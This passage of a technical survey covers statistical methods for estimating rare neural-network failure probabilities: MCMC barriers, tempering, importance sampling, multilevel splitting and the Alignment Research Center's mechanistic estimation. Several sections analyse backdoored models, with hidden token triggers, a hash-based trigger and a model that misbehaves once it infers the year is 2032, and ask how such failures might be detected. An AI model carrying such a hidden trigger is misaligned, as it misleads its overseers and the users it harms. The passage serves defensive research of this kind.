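| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 27 billion |

At B = 20, a run of a million steps has about one chance in 27,000 of crossing to the other well. The chain mixes quickly within its own well, so the run is worth about 87,000 independent draws for estimating that well's mean, but there would be no sign in those draws that a second well exists.

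MALA's Metropolis–Hastings correction removes ULA's bias, but it doesn't shorten the wait to cross this barrier, and its rejections make the wait slightly longer. Even with exactly the right long-run distribution, the chain spends only about one step in 840 million within 0.1 of the top of the barrier. It has to pass through that zone to reach the other side, because a typical step is only about 0.045 long.

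In one dimension, long jumps can carry a chain past the barrier. From −1, about 2% of random-walk proposals with σ = 2 land within one standard deviation of the other peak. But with 20 coordinates, and peaks equally narrow in each, the probability that such a proposal lands close to the other peak in every coordinate is around 10⁻³⁰.

For tilted targets, the barrier height depends on the analyst's choice of T. Suppose every path between two failure clusters passes through inputs whose score is 5 lower, and D is about equally dense along the way. The barrier height is then 5/T, which is 10 at T = 0.5 and 20 at T = 0.25. In the two-well example, that change makes the wait 11,000 times longer. Lowering T gives failures a larger share of the samples, but it also makes it harder for the chain to move between clusters.

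Conditioned targets can be even worse, because their density is zero below the level γ. If two clusters don't connect above γ and the gap between them is longer than any step the chain proposes, the chain never crosses it.

### Triggers on flat ground

Suppose a model behaves normally unless its input is one exact sequence of eight tokens. If D picks each token uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, the failure probability is

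p = (1/50,000)⁸ ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻³⁸.

Ordinary users would practically never type this sequence by accident, but anyone who knows it can make the model fail every time.

A network can implement such a trigger with a single unit that computes ReLU(m − 7), where m is the number of matching tokens. The unit outputs zero for every m up to 7, and its gradient is zero for every m below 7. Its output is therefore the same for a sequence with six correct tokens as for a sequence with none. The rest of the network makes the score fluctuate, but those fluctuations don't guide the chain toward the trigger.

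How hard the search is depends on how early the score begins to respond:

| Matching tokens needed before the score responds | Random inputs needed, on average, for a first response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,250 |
| 2 | 89 million |
| 4 | 9 × 10¹⁶ |
| 7 | 10³² |
| 8 | 4 × 10³⁷ |

If the score rose with each matching trigger token, a chain that replaces random tokens and keeps the improvements would find the whole trigger in about 1.1 million proposals on average, even though the failure probability would still be 2.6 × 10⁻³⁸. A chain can therefore reach a very rare failure if the score rises as the chain gets closer to it.

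Tilting the target toward failures doesn't help a chain find an isolated one if the score is constant everywhere else. Suppose that failing adds 87 to the log density. The single trigger sequence then holds about 60% of the target's probability, but a chain that swaps one token at a time still has to find it by chance, which takes on the order of 10³⁷ steps. Until then the chain accepts every proposal, so its acceptance rate is 100% even though it hasn't visited the sequence that holds most of the target's probability.

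### Remedies and what they require

The simplest remedy is to run many chains from different starting points. If a fraction b of starting points lead to a region, then k chains with independent starts all miss it with probability (1 − b)^k. For b = 1%, 300 chains all miss it about 5% of the time. For the eight-token trigger, b is hardly larger than p, so running more chains is little better than direct sampling.

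Running chains from many starting points also doesn't measure how much probability each region has. If 90 of 100 chains end up in the left well and no chain crosses to the other well, 90% of the pooled samples come from the left well because of where the chains started, even if the two wells are equally probable.

Tempering makes the barrier lower. It replaces the target π with π^β for some β below 1, which reduces a barrier of height B to βB. Replica exchange, also known as parallel tempering, runs chains at several values of β side by side and regularly proposes to swap the states of two of them. It accepts a swap between chains i and j with probability

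min{1, exp[(βᵢ − βⱼ)(U(xᵢ) − U(xⱼ))]}.

This rule preserves each chain's target distribution. In the two-well example with B = 20, a chain at β = 0.25 crosses between the wells about every 33,000 steps instead of every 27 billion, and the swaps pass the states it reaches down to the chain at β = 1.

Swaps succeed only if neighbouring chains visit states of similar density, so the number of chains needed typically grows like the square root of the dimension. Tempering also works badly when one region is much narrower than another. Suppose two regions in 20 dimensions are equally probable, but one is half as wide in every direction and its peak is therefore 2²⁰ times as high. At β = 0.25, the narrow region has only about 1/33,000 of the wide region's probability, so the chain at that β almost never finds it.

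In rare-failure problems, it is natural to temper only the score, by running chains at several values of T and leaving D unchanged. The hottest chain has infinite T, so its target is D itself, and drawing independent samples from D often takes little compute. Tempering does not help where the score is flat, because there is no barrier to lower.

A smoother score can help where the original score is flat. For example, an analyst might replace a yes-or-no verdict on a reply with the model's log probability of producing a harmful one. But the new score has to rise as inputs get closer to failure, and designing one may require knowing what the failure looks like. Counting how many tokens match the trigger would solve the eight-token problem, but that requires already knowing the trigger. A poorly chosen score can also create new barriers.

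The analyst can also seed the chain with a failure that a red team has already found, but this can bias the estimate in either direction. For example, if the seed lies in a region of probability 10⁻⁹ and an undiscovered region has probability 10⁻⁶, a chain that stays near the seed will give an estimate about 1,000 times too low.

The opposite error can occur in multilevel splitting. Suppose D exceeds a level with probability 10⁻³, 1,000 samples represent the inputs above that level, and the analyst replaces one of them with a known failure. That failure's region now counts for 1/1,000 of the inputs above the level. If its true share is one in a million, and no other sample leads to a failure, the estimate is 10⁻⁶ when the truth is 10⁻⁹. Burn-in doesn't remove the error if the chain can't leave the region. It is safer to use the known failure only to design an importance-sampling distribution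 with a computable density, because the weights then correct for the choice.

### Estimators that need an example

Importance sampling and multilevel splitting return a positive estimate only if at least one of their samples is a failure, so estimation by these methods is at least as hard as finding a failure. If nobody can find one with the available computing power, both methods return zero, whatever p is.

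Wu and Hilton illustrate the limit with SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits, called its hash. It is quick to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to find an input with a given hash. Suppose a model fails only when the hash of its input equals one particular value. If hashes of random inputs behave like random bits, as cryptographers assume, p is about 2⁻²⁵⁶, or 9 × 10⁻⁷⁸. Finding a failing input by trial and error would take around 10⁷⁷ attempts, or more than 10⁵¹ years at a billion billion attempts per second.

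A smoother score wouldn't help either. Changing one bit of the input unpredictably changes about half the bits of the hash, so an input whose hash is nearly right is no closer to a failing input than any other. Yet a person who reads the code can estimate the probability in a minute by reasoning about how the model works and assuming that the bits behave randomly.

### Estimating from the model's internals

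The Alignment Research Center wants to automate that kind of reasoning for neural networks. In Hilton's example of a model that misbehaves once it infers that the year is 2032, three neurons might each detect a different detail of the input, such as the president's name. An algorithm examining the network could find that all three firing together would cause the failure, even without an input that makes them do so. Methods that extrapolate from a model's activations, such as Quadratic Logit Decomposition, are an early step in this direction because they can return a positive estimate of the failure probability without a failing input.

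The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* considers a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with probability 10⁻⁶. Multiplying the probabilities gives 10⁻¹⁸, and the post estimates that this approach takes about 3 million samples, compared with 10¹⁸ for direct sampling. Three million is optimistic, because with a million samples per condition, each condition occurs only once on average, and the chance that every condition occurs at least once is about 25%. If any condition never occurs, the estimated product is zero. With 100 million samples per condition, the relative error of the product is about 17%, and the total of 300 million samples is still far below 10¹⁸.

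The estimate depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If the first two always cause the third, the true probability is 10⁻¹², a million times higher than the estimate. An algorithm would have to establish from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, because samples of the separate conditions can't show it at these probabilities.

Under the Center's general conjecture, the "matching sampling principle", every type of network has an estimator that takes the weights and an explanation of their structure, uses about as much computation as N runs of the network, and has an average squared error no larger than that of N random samples. The explanation can be about as long as the weights, and no human needs to understand it. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term that has no formal definition yet. Roughly, it can't treat untested inputs as similar to tested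 ones without identifying a reason. If it has checked 100 of 2ⁿ possible inputs, got an output of 1 each time and found no reason for the pattern, and would otherwise estimate an average of zero, it should return 100/2ⁿ, whereas random sampling would give 1.

Matching the accuracy of sampling would not by itself solve the rare-failure problem. If the failure probability is p, a single run has variance p(1 − p), so an estimator that matches N runs is allowed a squared error of p(1 − p)/N. An estimator that always returned zero would have a squared error of p², which is within that limit whenever p is below about 1/N. The Alignment Research Center is betting that a mechanistic estimator good enough to match sampling everywhere would do much better on highly structured networks, including trained ones.

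### The result for wide random networks

The clearest success so far is on networks with random weights, which have no learned structure. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate weight matrices with an activation function such as ReLU. Given the weights of one such network, their algorithm estimates its average output over Gaussian inputs without running it on any input.

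It works with cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with the means and covariances. The higher cumulants measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian, and for an exact Gaussian they are zero. The algorithm proceeds layer by layer:

1. Start with the cumulants of the input distribution, which are known exactly.
2. At each weight matrix, compute the new cumulants from the old ones by linear algebra.
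3. At each activation function, approximate the new cumulants with a truncated series, keeping only those up to some order K.
4. At the output, read off the mean.

In a wide random network, the cumulants that the algorithm drops have little effect. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, the algorithm reaches a squared error of ε² in time of order n/ε², where n is the width, compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n².

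The algorithm was also tested on rare events, using networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. The last ReLU was replaced with a test for whether a value exceeds 3, and the task was to estimate how often it does. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its relative error was below 30% for probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times lower than 1/5,695. Direct sampling would need more than 6 million samples for the same accuracy. The algorithm outperformed every baseline down to probabilities of roughly 2 × 10⁻⁸.

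These savings are in arithmetic operations. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, because nobody has seriously optimised the code. A more basic problem is that their advantage shrinks as networks get deeper. For average outputs at width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they do worse than sampling once K reaches 4. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with the Center to find better methods for random networks, describes trained networks as "remarkably hard".

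Training makes the dropped cumulants matter. The eight-token trigger is an extreme example, because it depends on eight inputs matching at once, and statistics on pairs or triples of inputs would contain almost no information about it. An estimator with information about the unit computing ReLU(m − 7) could get the right answer immediately by multiplying eight probabilities of 1/50,000. But Hilton concedes that an algorithm can't necessarily tell efficiently whether a network contains a backdoor, so the estimator may have to be given that information. The Center proposes building the explanation during training and updating it as the weights change.

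### Could the general problem be impossible?

We have good reasons to doubt that this approach can work for a large language model. Suppose we prompt a chatbot with a few random words and want the probability that its reply ends with one particular threat. The reply could reach that ending in a vast number of ways, each very unlikely. There may be no short list of internal conditions whose probabilities an algorithm could multiply. If the chatbot can search the web, the probability also depends on what other people have written there.

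Estimating the failure probability is also difficult because it depends on how properties of the inputs are correlated. Suppose a failure requires three properties of a prompt, each present in one prompt in 10,000. If they are independent, the probability is 10⁻¹², but if the same few users tend to produce all three, it could be close to 10⁻⁴. That correlation comes from the users, and the model's weights may contain no information about it. Wu and colleagues list input distributions known only through samples among the open challenges.

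They respond to the broader doubt by conjecturing that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure, provided it has the record of how training selected the weights. They accept that this is bold. It would imply, for example, that an algorithm could estimate how often one chess network beats another without playing any games. Hilton likewise agrees that a method covering long conversations and calls to outside programs sounds "scarily ambitious".

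Deliberate triggers may be an easier case than the chatbot's threat. A model that misbehaves only on a trigger must contain some mechanism that detects it, and an algorithm could look for that mechanism. A correct probability might still be of little use, since a developer who learned that p was 10⁻⁷⁷ would see no reason to worry. Hilton suggests describing the input distribution indirectly, for instance as all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros. Nobody can sample from that distribution, but an estimator that analyzes the network might not need samples.

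## Turning samples into a probability

A sampler aimed at failures produces them far more often than D does. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting correct for this but go wrong in different ways.

### Importance sampling and its best proposal

Let q be the distribution that produces the samples, usually called the proposal distribution. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) turns the failure probability into an average under q:

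p = Σ D(x) · 1{x fails} = Σ q(x) · w(x) · 1{x fails}, where w(x) = D(x)/q(x).

With n draws from q, the estimate is therefore

p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · 1{xᵢ fails}.

It is unbiased if q can produce every failing input that D can. For independent draws, its variance is

Var(p̂) = (E_q[w² · 1{x fails}] − p²) / n.

The variance is zero if w(x) · 1{x fails} equals p on every draw. This requires q to be D conditioned on failure, so that it produces only failures, each with probability q(x) = D(x)/p. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because its weights contain p, the quantity being estimated. A good practical proposal approximates it by sampling mostly failures, in proportions similar to those under D.

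Suppose D is a standard Gaussian and the model fails above 4.75, so p is about 10⁻⁶. If the analyst draws from a Gaussian centred on 4.75 and weights each draw x by exp(4.75²/2 − 4.75x), about 540 runs give a relative error of 10%. Direct sampling needs about 10⁸ runs for the same error.

### How the weights go wrong

The variance depends on the square of the weight, so a proposal with tails that are too thin can ruin the estimate. Take a standard Gaussian for D and a Gaussian proposal with mean zero and variance σ². Then

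w(x) = σ · exp(x²/(2σ²) − x²/2),

and E_q[w²] is proportional to the integral of exp(x²/(2σ²) − x²). This is finite only if σ² is above one half. At one half or below, the variance is infinite, including for a failure event such as X > 4.75. If D is a Student's t, every Gaussian proposal gives infinite variance for such an event, however wide the proposal is, because the weight grows almost as fast as exp(x²/(2σ²)).

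An analyst may see no sign of this in the samples. Suppose D is a Student's t with three degrees of freedom, the model fails above 10, and the proposal is a Gaussian with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. About 46% of the failure probability lies above 13, but 1,000 draws include only 1.35 values above 13 on average, and about a quarter of runs include none. A run with none gives an estimate about 46% too low, with a calculated relative error of only about 6%. A single draw at 15, however, would make the estimate about 40 times too high.

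Analysts often summarise the weights of the failing samples by the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ². It equals the number of samples when all weights are equal and falls toward 1 when one weight dominates, a condition called weight degeneracy. A low value is a clear sign that the estimate may be unreliable, but a high value doesn't prove that it is sound. For example, the effective sample size is about 200 in the run with no draw above 13, which looks adequate.

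A second failure region can cause the same problem. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, warn that importance sampling may do worse than direct sampling when the rare event has two or more likely forms. If the model fails below −4.75 as well as above 4.75, a proposal centred on 4.75 will practically never produce a negative failure, so nearly every run will return half the true probability. Drawing half the samples from a Gaussian centred on −4.75 and using the mixture density in the weights solves the problem, but the analyst has to know about the second region.

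Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, reject importance sampling for neural networks because it scales poorly with dimension. Small mismatches between the proposal and D multiply across coordinates. If D is a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions and the proposal's variance is 1.2 in every coordinate, then E_q[w²] is about 1.3 million, so a million draws from the proposal are worth less than one draw from D. But high dimension does not cause this problem if the proposal differs from D in only a few directions. For example, shifting one coordinate of a 1,000-dimensional Gaussian produces the same weights as shifting a one-dimensional Gaussian by the same amount.

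### Exponential tilting and the choice of T

For the tilted target q(x) = D(x) · exp(s(x)/T)/Z, the density D cancels from the weight:

w(x) = Z · exp(−s(x)/T).

Wu and Hilton note that this q maximises E_q[s] − T · KL(q‖D), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Tilting therefore achieves the highest average score for a given KL divergence from D, and T sets the penalty for diverging.

In the Gaussian example with s(x) = x, tilting moves the centre from 0 to 1/T, and Z is exp(1/(2T²)). The table gives the errors for independent draws when Z is known.

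| T | Centre of the samples | Share that fail | Relative error with 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no tilt) | 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 3,100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.3% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 60% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 10 | Nearly 100% | 6,300% |

The strongest tilt does worse than direct sampling, even though nearly every sample is a failure. Under D, most failures lie just above 4.75, but the tilted samples lie around 10. A typical run of 1,000 draws gives an estimate near 10⁻¹¹, which is tens of thousands of times too low. A high failure rate among the samples is therefore a poor reason to lower T further.

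### The unknown normalising constant

A Markov chain can sample the tilted target without knowing Z, but the weights contain it. Wu and Hilton estimate Z from the chain's own samples with the harmonic-mean identity:

E_q[exp(−s(x)/T)] = Σ [D(x) · exp(s(x)/T)/Z] · exp(−s(x)/T) = 1/Z.

Substituting this estimate of Z gives

p̂ = Σᵢ exp(−s(xᵢ)/T) · 1{xᵢ fails} / Σᵢ exp(−s(xᵢ)/T).

This ratio is no longer unbiased, but it converges to p as the chain gets longer. Its known weakness is that the denominator depends mostly on low-scoring inputs, which the tilted chain rarely visits. At T = 0.2 in the Gaussian example, the samples lie around 5, but most of the average of exp(−5x) comes from inputs near 0. Estimating Z to within 10% this way would take about 7 × 10¹² independent draws, far more than direct sampling needs to estimate p. A typical run of 1,000 draws misses the inputs near 0, so it overestimates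 Z and gives a failure probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 20 times too high.

With a milder tilt the identity works better. At T = 0.5, 1,000 draws give Z with a relative error of about 23%, but only about three of them are failures. An analyst can avoid this conflict by using a ladder of tilts and estimating the ratio between neighbouring constants:

Z(T′)/Z(T) = E_q[exp(s(x)/T′ − s(x)/T)], with x drawn at temperature T.

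In the Gaussian example, suppose the ladder moves the centre from 0 to 5 in five equal steps, with 1,000 independent draws to estimate each ratio. Multiplying the five estimates gives Z with a relative error of about 9%, because neighbouring distributions overlap well.

A bridge estimator improves each ratio by using samples from both neighbours. If f₀ and f₁ are the two densities without their constants, then

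Z₁/Z₀ = E_q₀[f₁ · h] / E_q₁[f₀ · h]

for any positive function h that keeps the averages finite. The analyst can choose h to emphasise the region where both distributions have plenty of samples.

The multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR), a method from computational chemistry, extends this to a whole ladder. Dorman and Gillman use it for language-model replies. MBAR treats the pooled samples as draws from one mixture. If N_k of the N samples come from temperature T_k, each sample gets the weight

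w(x) = 1 / Σ_k [(N_k/N) · exp(s(x)/T_k) / Z_k],

and the constants must satisfy

Z_k = (1/N) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · exp(s(xᵢ)/T_k).

The weights and the constants depend on each other, so a computer solves the equations by iteration. The failure probability is then (1/N) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · 1{xᵢ fails}.

It helps to include N₀ direct draws from D, for which Z is exactly 1. They fix the overall scale, which the equations alone don't determine, and they keep every weight at or below N/N₀. Dorman and Gillman's pool of about 7 million samples includes 200,000 direct draws, which caps the weights at about 35. MBAR can't correct for a chain that has missed part of its target. It also needs each stretch of the ladder to overlap with the next, because without overlap the samples contain almost no information about the ratio between their constants.

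### Multilevel splitting step by step

Multilevel splitting needs no normalising constant. It works with a population of N inputs, usually called particles:

1. Draw N particles from D and compute their scores.
2. Set the level L so that a chosen share of the particles, such as the top 10%, lies above it. If L reaches the failure threshold, go to step 6.
3. Discard the particles below L and record the share that survived.
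4. Copy randomly chosen survivors until there are N particles again.
5. Move the copies with a Markov chain whose target is D restricted to scores of at least L. Then return to step 2.
6. Record the share of particles that fail, and multiply all the recorded shares.

The chain in step 5 can use any move that leaves D unchanged, as long as it rejects moves to scores below L. For standard Gaussian inputs, Elfverson, Scheichl and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Multilevel Subset Simulation with Selective Refinement*, use

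x′ = √(1 − η²) · x + η · ξ,

where ξ is a new standard Gaussian vector and η, between 0 and 1, controls the length of the move. If x has the standard Gaussian distribution, so does x′. The only rejections are therefore those at the level, however many dimensions there are.

If failure is impossible, the levels keep rising without ever reaching the threshold. Webb and colleagues therefore stop the algorithm and return zero when the running product falls below a chosen minimum. This zero means "below the minimum", provided the particles have explored each level properly.

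### The error with 1,000 particles

Suppose p = 10⁻⁶, N = 1,000, and each level keeps the top 10%. The population starts with 1,000 evaluations of the model. At each of the next five levels, the analyst keeps the 100 survivors and generates 900 new particles, so the total is

1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 evaluations.

This assumes that one move makes each new particle independent of the one it was copied from. Each estimated share then has a squared relative error of (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. The six squared errors add up to 0.054, which gives a relative error of about 23%. Direct sampling would need about 2 × 10⁷ runs for the same accuracy.

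Discarding fewer particles at each level reduces the error but requires more levels:

| Share kept at each level | Times the population is refreshed | Evaluations | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 5,500 | 23% |
| 50% | 19 | 10,500 | 14% |
| 75% | 48 | 13,000 | 13% |
| All but one particle | About 13,800 | 14,800 | 12% |

To reduce the relative error to 10% by adding particles, the first version would need about 30,000 evaluations and the others about 21,000. Cérou and Guyader suggest keeping 75%, which already gives nearly all of the benefit.

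Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela (2015), in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting*, study the version that discards a fixed number of particles at each step. They prove that for large N the estimate is approximately Gaussian, with a relative error of

√(−ln p / N).

With 1,000 particles, the relative error is 12% at p = 10⁻⁶ and only 17% at p = 10⁻¹². The relative error of direct sampling would grow a thousandfold over the same range.

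These figures are the best case. Cérou and Guyader's formula for the variance has extra terms that vanish only if each move makes a particle's position independent of its starting point. Elfverson and colleagues multiply the squared error at each level by 1 + φ, where φ measures the correlation between successive states of the chain. With φ = 3 at the five levels that use a chain, the relative error in the first row rises from 23% to 43%. Errors can also carry over from one level to the next, because the particles at each level descend from those at the level before. In the worst case, the six errors of 9.5% add up to 57%, even with φ = 0.

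The usual fix is to apply more moves before setting the next level. With ten moves per new particle, the example takes 46,000 evaluations instead of 5,500, still far fewer than direct sampling needs.

### When splitting is unbiased

In the simplest case, the levels are fixed in advance and new independent samples are drawn above each one. Bréhier (2015), in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, writes the estimate as a product of independent averages. Because the averages are independent and each is unbiased, their product is also unbiased.

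*Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proves that the probability estimate is unbiased even though the adaptive levels depend on the same samples as the estimate. The result holds for any number of particles and any number discarded at each step, but it requires exact independent draws above each level and a score with no ties.

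Draws from a real chain aren't independent. If the levels are fixed in advance, the estimate from the algorithm above is still unbiased, even when the chain mixes poorly. This is because the first particles are exact draws from D, copying survivors at random preserves each region's expected share, and the moves leave the restricted distribution unchanged. If the levels are adaptive, Metropolis–Hastings moves introduce a bias, but Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset note that it vanishes as the number of moves per level grows. Cérou and Guyader prove that the adaptive estimate converges to p as the number of particles grows, with the same limiting variance as optimally placed fixed levels.

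An unbiased estimate can still be wrong in nearly every run. Suppose the score leads the particles toward a failure region of probability 10⁻⁹, and the chain's moves can't reach a second failure region of probability 10⁻⁶. A run with 1,000 particles finds the second region only if one of the initial draws lands there, which happens about once in 1,000 runs. That run gives an estimate of around 10⁻³, and the others give around 10⁻⁹. The average is correct, at about 10⁻⁶, but splitting finds the second region no more often than 1,000 direct draws would.

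Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, connect this pattern to "apparent bias". Every estimator in their experiments was unbiased, but different scores sometimes produced confidence intervals that didn't overlap because there were too few runs to include the rare large estimates.

Their theorem concerns random processes that unfold step by step. To replace a discarded path, the algorithm copies a surviving path up to the point where it first passed the level, then generates a new continuation. A language model's reply is such a process if the state includes all the text so far, so the model can write a new ending from the copied text. This requires no Metropolis–Hastings chain, and the estimate is unbiased for any score and any number of particles, even with adaptive levels. For processes in continuous time, however,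 *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) notes that existing implementations of splitting are generally biased.

Tied scores need careful handling in every version. Suppose a grader gives 950 of 1,000 particles a score of 0 and the other 50 a score of 0.25, and the algorithm is supposed to keep the top 10%. The level is then 0. If the algorithm keeps every particle scoring at least 0, it discards none and makes no progress. If it keeps only those scoring above 0, 50 particles remain and the correct factor is 0.05. Software that multiplies by the intended 0.1 instead doubles the estimate, and the error grows if this happens at several levels. If all 1,000 particles have the same score, keeping only those above the level leaves none, and the estimate is zero.

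### Why ULA's bias multiplies across levels

Running ULA inside each level and rejecting only the moves that fall below it keeps the particles in the right region but doesn't correct their distribution within it. For example, on a standard Gaussian with h = 0.1, ULA's long-run variance is 1.053, so the particles sample that wider Gaussian restricted to the level.

For failures above 4.75 and levels that keep 10%, the first share is correct because the initial particles come directly from D. Each of the five later shares is about 11% too high. These errors multiply, so the final estimate is about 70% too high, and more particles or longer chains would not reduce the error. At p = 10⁻¹² there are eleven later shares, and the estimate is more than three times too high. The same problem makes the adaptive version set its levels too high and reach the failure threshold too soon.

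MALA's Metropolis–Hastings correction exactly preserves D restricted to the level, so there is no such error to multiply. MALA can still mix poorly, which increases the variance and, with adaptive levels, leaves some bias.

For Gaussian inputs, Elfverson and colleagues' move has the same advantage and doesn't need a density ratio.

### Choosing between the two routes

Importance sampling is the better choice when the analyst can draw independently from a proposal with a fully known density and has good reason to think it covers the important failures. The proposal could be a shifted Gaussian or a product of separate token distributions. The estimate is then unbiased, needs no burn-in, and can be very accurate with a few hundred runs.

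When only a Markov chain can produce failures, the analyst must choose between splitting and a ladder of tilts. With ideal sampling, the two methods need similar amounts of computation. In the Gaussian example, 5,000 draws for Z and 1,000 more at T = 0.2 give p with a relative error of about 12%, compared with 23% for splitting with 5,500 evaluations. Poor mixing could easily outweigh this difference, so the choice should depend mainly on the score and on how the chain moves.

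Splitting uses only the ranking of the scores, so replacing s by s³ changes nothing, and there is no temperature to choose. Tilting depends on the scale of the score, and a few inputs with extreme values can trap the chain, which is partly why Dorman and Gillman capped their score. Splitting is therefore safer when the score has many distinct values but no natural scale, or when gradients are unavailable.

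Tilting is often better when the score takes only a few values, because tied scores cause it no special difficulty. It also lets a chain pass through lower-scoring inputs between clusters of failures, which a chain restricted to a level can't do. A ladder of tilts should end with MBAR or a bridge estimator, because the harmonic-mean identity is reliable only for mild tilts.

Splitting can save further computation when a faster approximation to the score is available. Particles far from failure don't need precise scores, so Elfverson and colleagues use coarse simulations at the early levels and detailed ones near the threshold. On a groundwater problem, this reached a relative error of 25% with less than a sixtieth of the computation that standard subset simulation needed. Their method requires a known bound on the error of each coarse simulation so that it doesn't discard true failures early.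 A small neural network used to approximate a large one would usually have no such bound.

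## Image classifiers and other continuous inputs

Webb and colleagues first used multilevel splitting on neural networks, and later studies of image classifiers have mostly kept their set-up. The analyst takes an image that the network classifies correctly, adds random noise to every pixel, and estimates how often the predicted label changes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and D is uniform over all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. The score is the largest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the right one, so the network fails when the score reaches zero or more. The resulting probability applies to one image under one kind of noise, and it can differ enormously between images.

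### Checks against direct sampling and formal proof

Webb and colleagues first used a network small enough for formal verification, which proves mathematically whether any allowed input violates a stated property. The network takes six inputs and predicts whether two cars will collide. It comes with 500 properties, of which 172 are violated by at least one allowed input and 328 by none.

Splitting and direct sampling both returned zero for all 328 properties without violations, as any sampler would, so only the other 172 properties test whether the methods can find failures. Direct sampling with 10 billion draws found no violations of eight of these, so their violation probabilities are probably below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Splitting found violations of all 172, using 10,000 particles and 1,000 random-walk Metropolis moves per particle at each level. Formal verification confirms that those eight properties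 can be violated, but it doesn't provide probabilities to compare with splitting's estimates.

Webb and colleagues then studied image classifiers. For MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), they used networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they used a DenseNet with about two million parameters. The number of direct draws determines the last column of the table below.

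| Test | Direct draws | Time for direct sampling | Time for splitting | Smallest p that direct sampling gives to within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car collisions | 10 billion | 3 minutes | 3 seconds | 10⁻⁸ |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 5 billion | 20 minutes | A few minutes | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 million | 1 hour | 5 to 15 minutes | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

Splitting and direct sampling agreed wherever direct sampling produced enough failures. Splitting also gave estimates down to a floor of e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹, but no independent method checks those below the range of direct sampling. With this many pixels, probabilities can easily be this small. If the failures on an MNIST image filled half the noise range in 361 of its 784 pixels and the whole range in the rest, their probability would be around 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

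The experiments also qualify the advice to keep 75% of the particles at each level. Webb and colleagues found that keeping 25% or 50% biased the estimates of rarer failures unless each particle made many moves. When they kept 10% on the collision network, the number of moves made little difference. This is probably because keeping more particles requires more levels, and imperfect mixing adds some error at each one. CIFAR-10, which has about four times as many input dimensions as MNIST, needed more moves per level for similar accuracy.

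Estimating a probability can also reveal changes that a yes-or-no proof would miss. Webb and colleagues tracked an MNIST network's robustness while training it to withstand noise of up to ε = 0.1. Robustness at ε = 0.2 also improved, but at ε = 0.3 it began to decline after about 20 passes through the data. The formal certification method ran out of memory at both larger noise levels.

### A verdict from two particles

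Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, ask only whether p is below a critical value the user chooses. Their algorithm is the version of splitting that replaces only the lowest-scoring of N particles at each step. If the replacements were independent draws, the number of replacements needed before all N particles fail would have a Poisson distribution with mean N · ln(1/p).

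The network passes if at least one particle has not failed by step m. The user can choose m so that a network whose p equals the critical value would pass only 1% of the time. For two particles and a critical value of 10⁻¹⁰, m is 64. With 40 moves per step, the test takes about 2,560 model runs. Direct sampling would need about 46 billion runs without a failure to support the same claim.

Two particles are too few to estimate p itself. At p = 10⁻¹⁵, a typical run takes about 69 steps and halves its estimate at each one. It ends near 2 × 10⁻²¹, which is 600,000 times too low. The average over runs is still correct because rare runs take far fewer steps and give much higher estimates.

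The sampler's verdict can also be wrong. Tit and colleagues tested 45 collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft on five properties each. The formal verifier ERAN settled 219 of the 225 cases, finding 107 safe and 112 unsafe. With a critical value of 10⁻⁵⁰, the sampler passed all 107 safe cases but also nine of the unsafe ones. Ten repetitions gave the same verdicts.

Tit and colleagues attribute the nine errors to a critical value that was still too high, but it is more likely that the chains never reached the failures. After the first step, both particles descend from a single starting point, so little prevents the sampler from following the score into the wrong region. The paper's explanation is hard to believe because these networks have only five inputs. A region with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ would span about 10⁻¹⁰ of each input's allowed range, which is finer than standard 32-bit arithmetic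 can resolve.

On MNIST with ε = 0.1, the sampler passed 85% of images at a critical value of 10⁻³⁵, while a faster, incomplete form of verification certified 22%. That verifier can reject safe images and the sampler can pass unsafe ones, so the true share of images with no failures is between 22% and 85%. The sampler scales much better. On ImageNet, a standard collection of full-size photographs, it averaged between 1,037 and 1,537 model runs per image at a critical value of 10⁻¹⁵.

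### What gradients gained

To give Langevin chains a gradient to follow, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, replace the hard levels of splitting with a smooth ladder of targets:

D(x) · exp(−β · max(−s(x), 0)) / Z(β).

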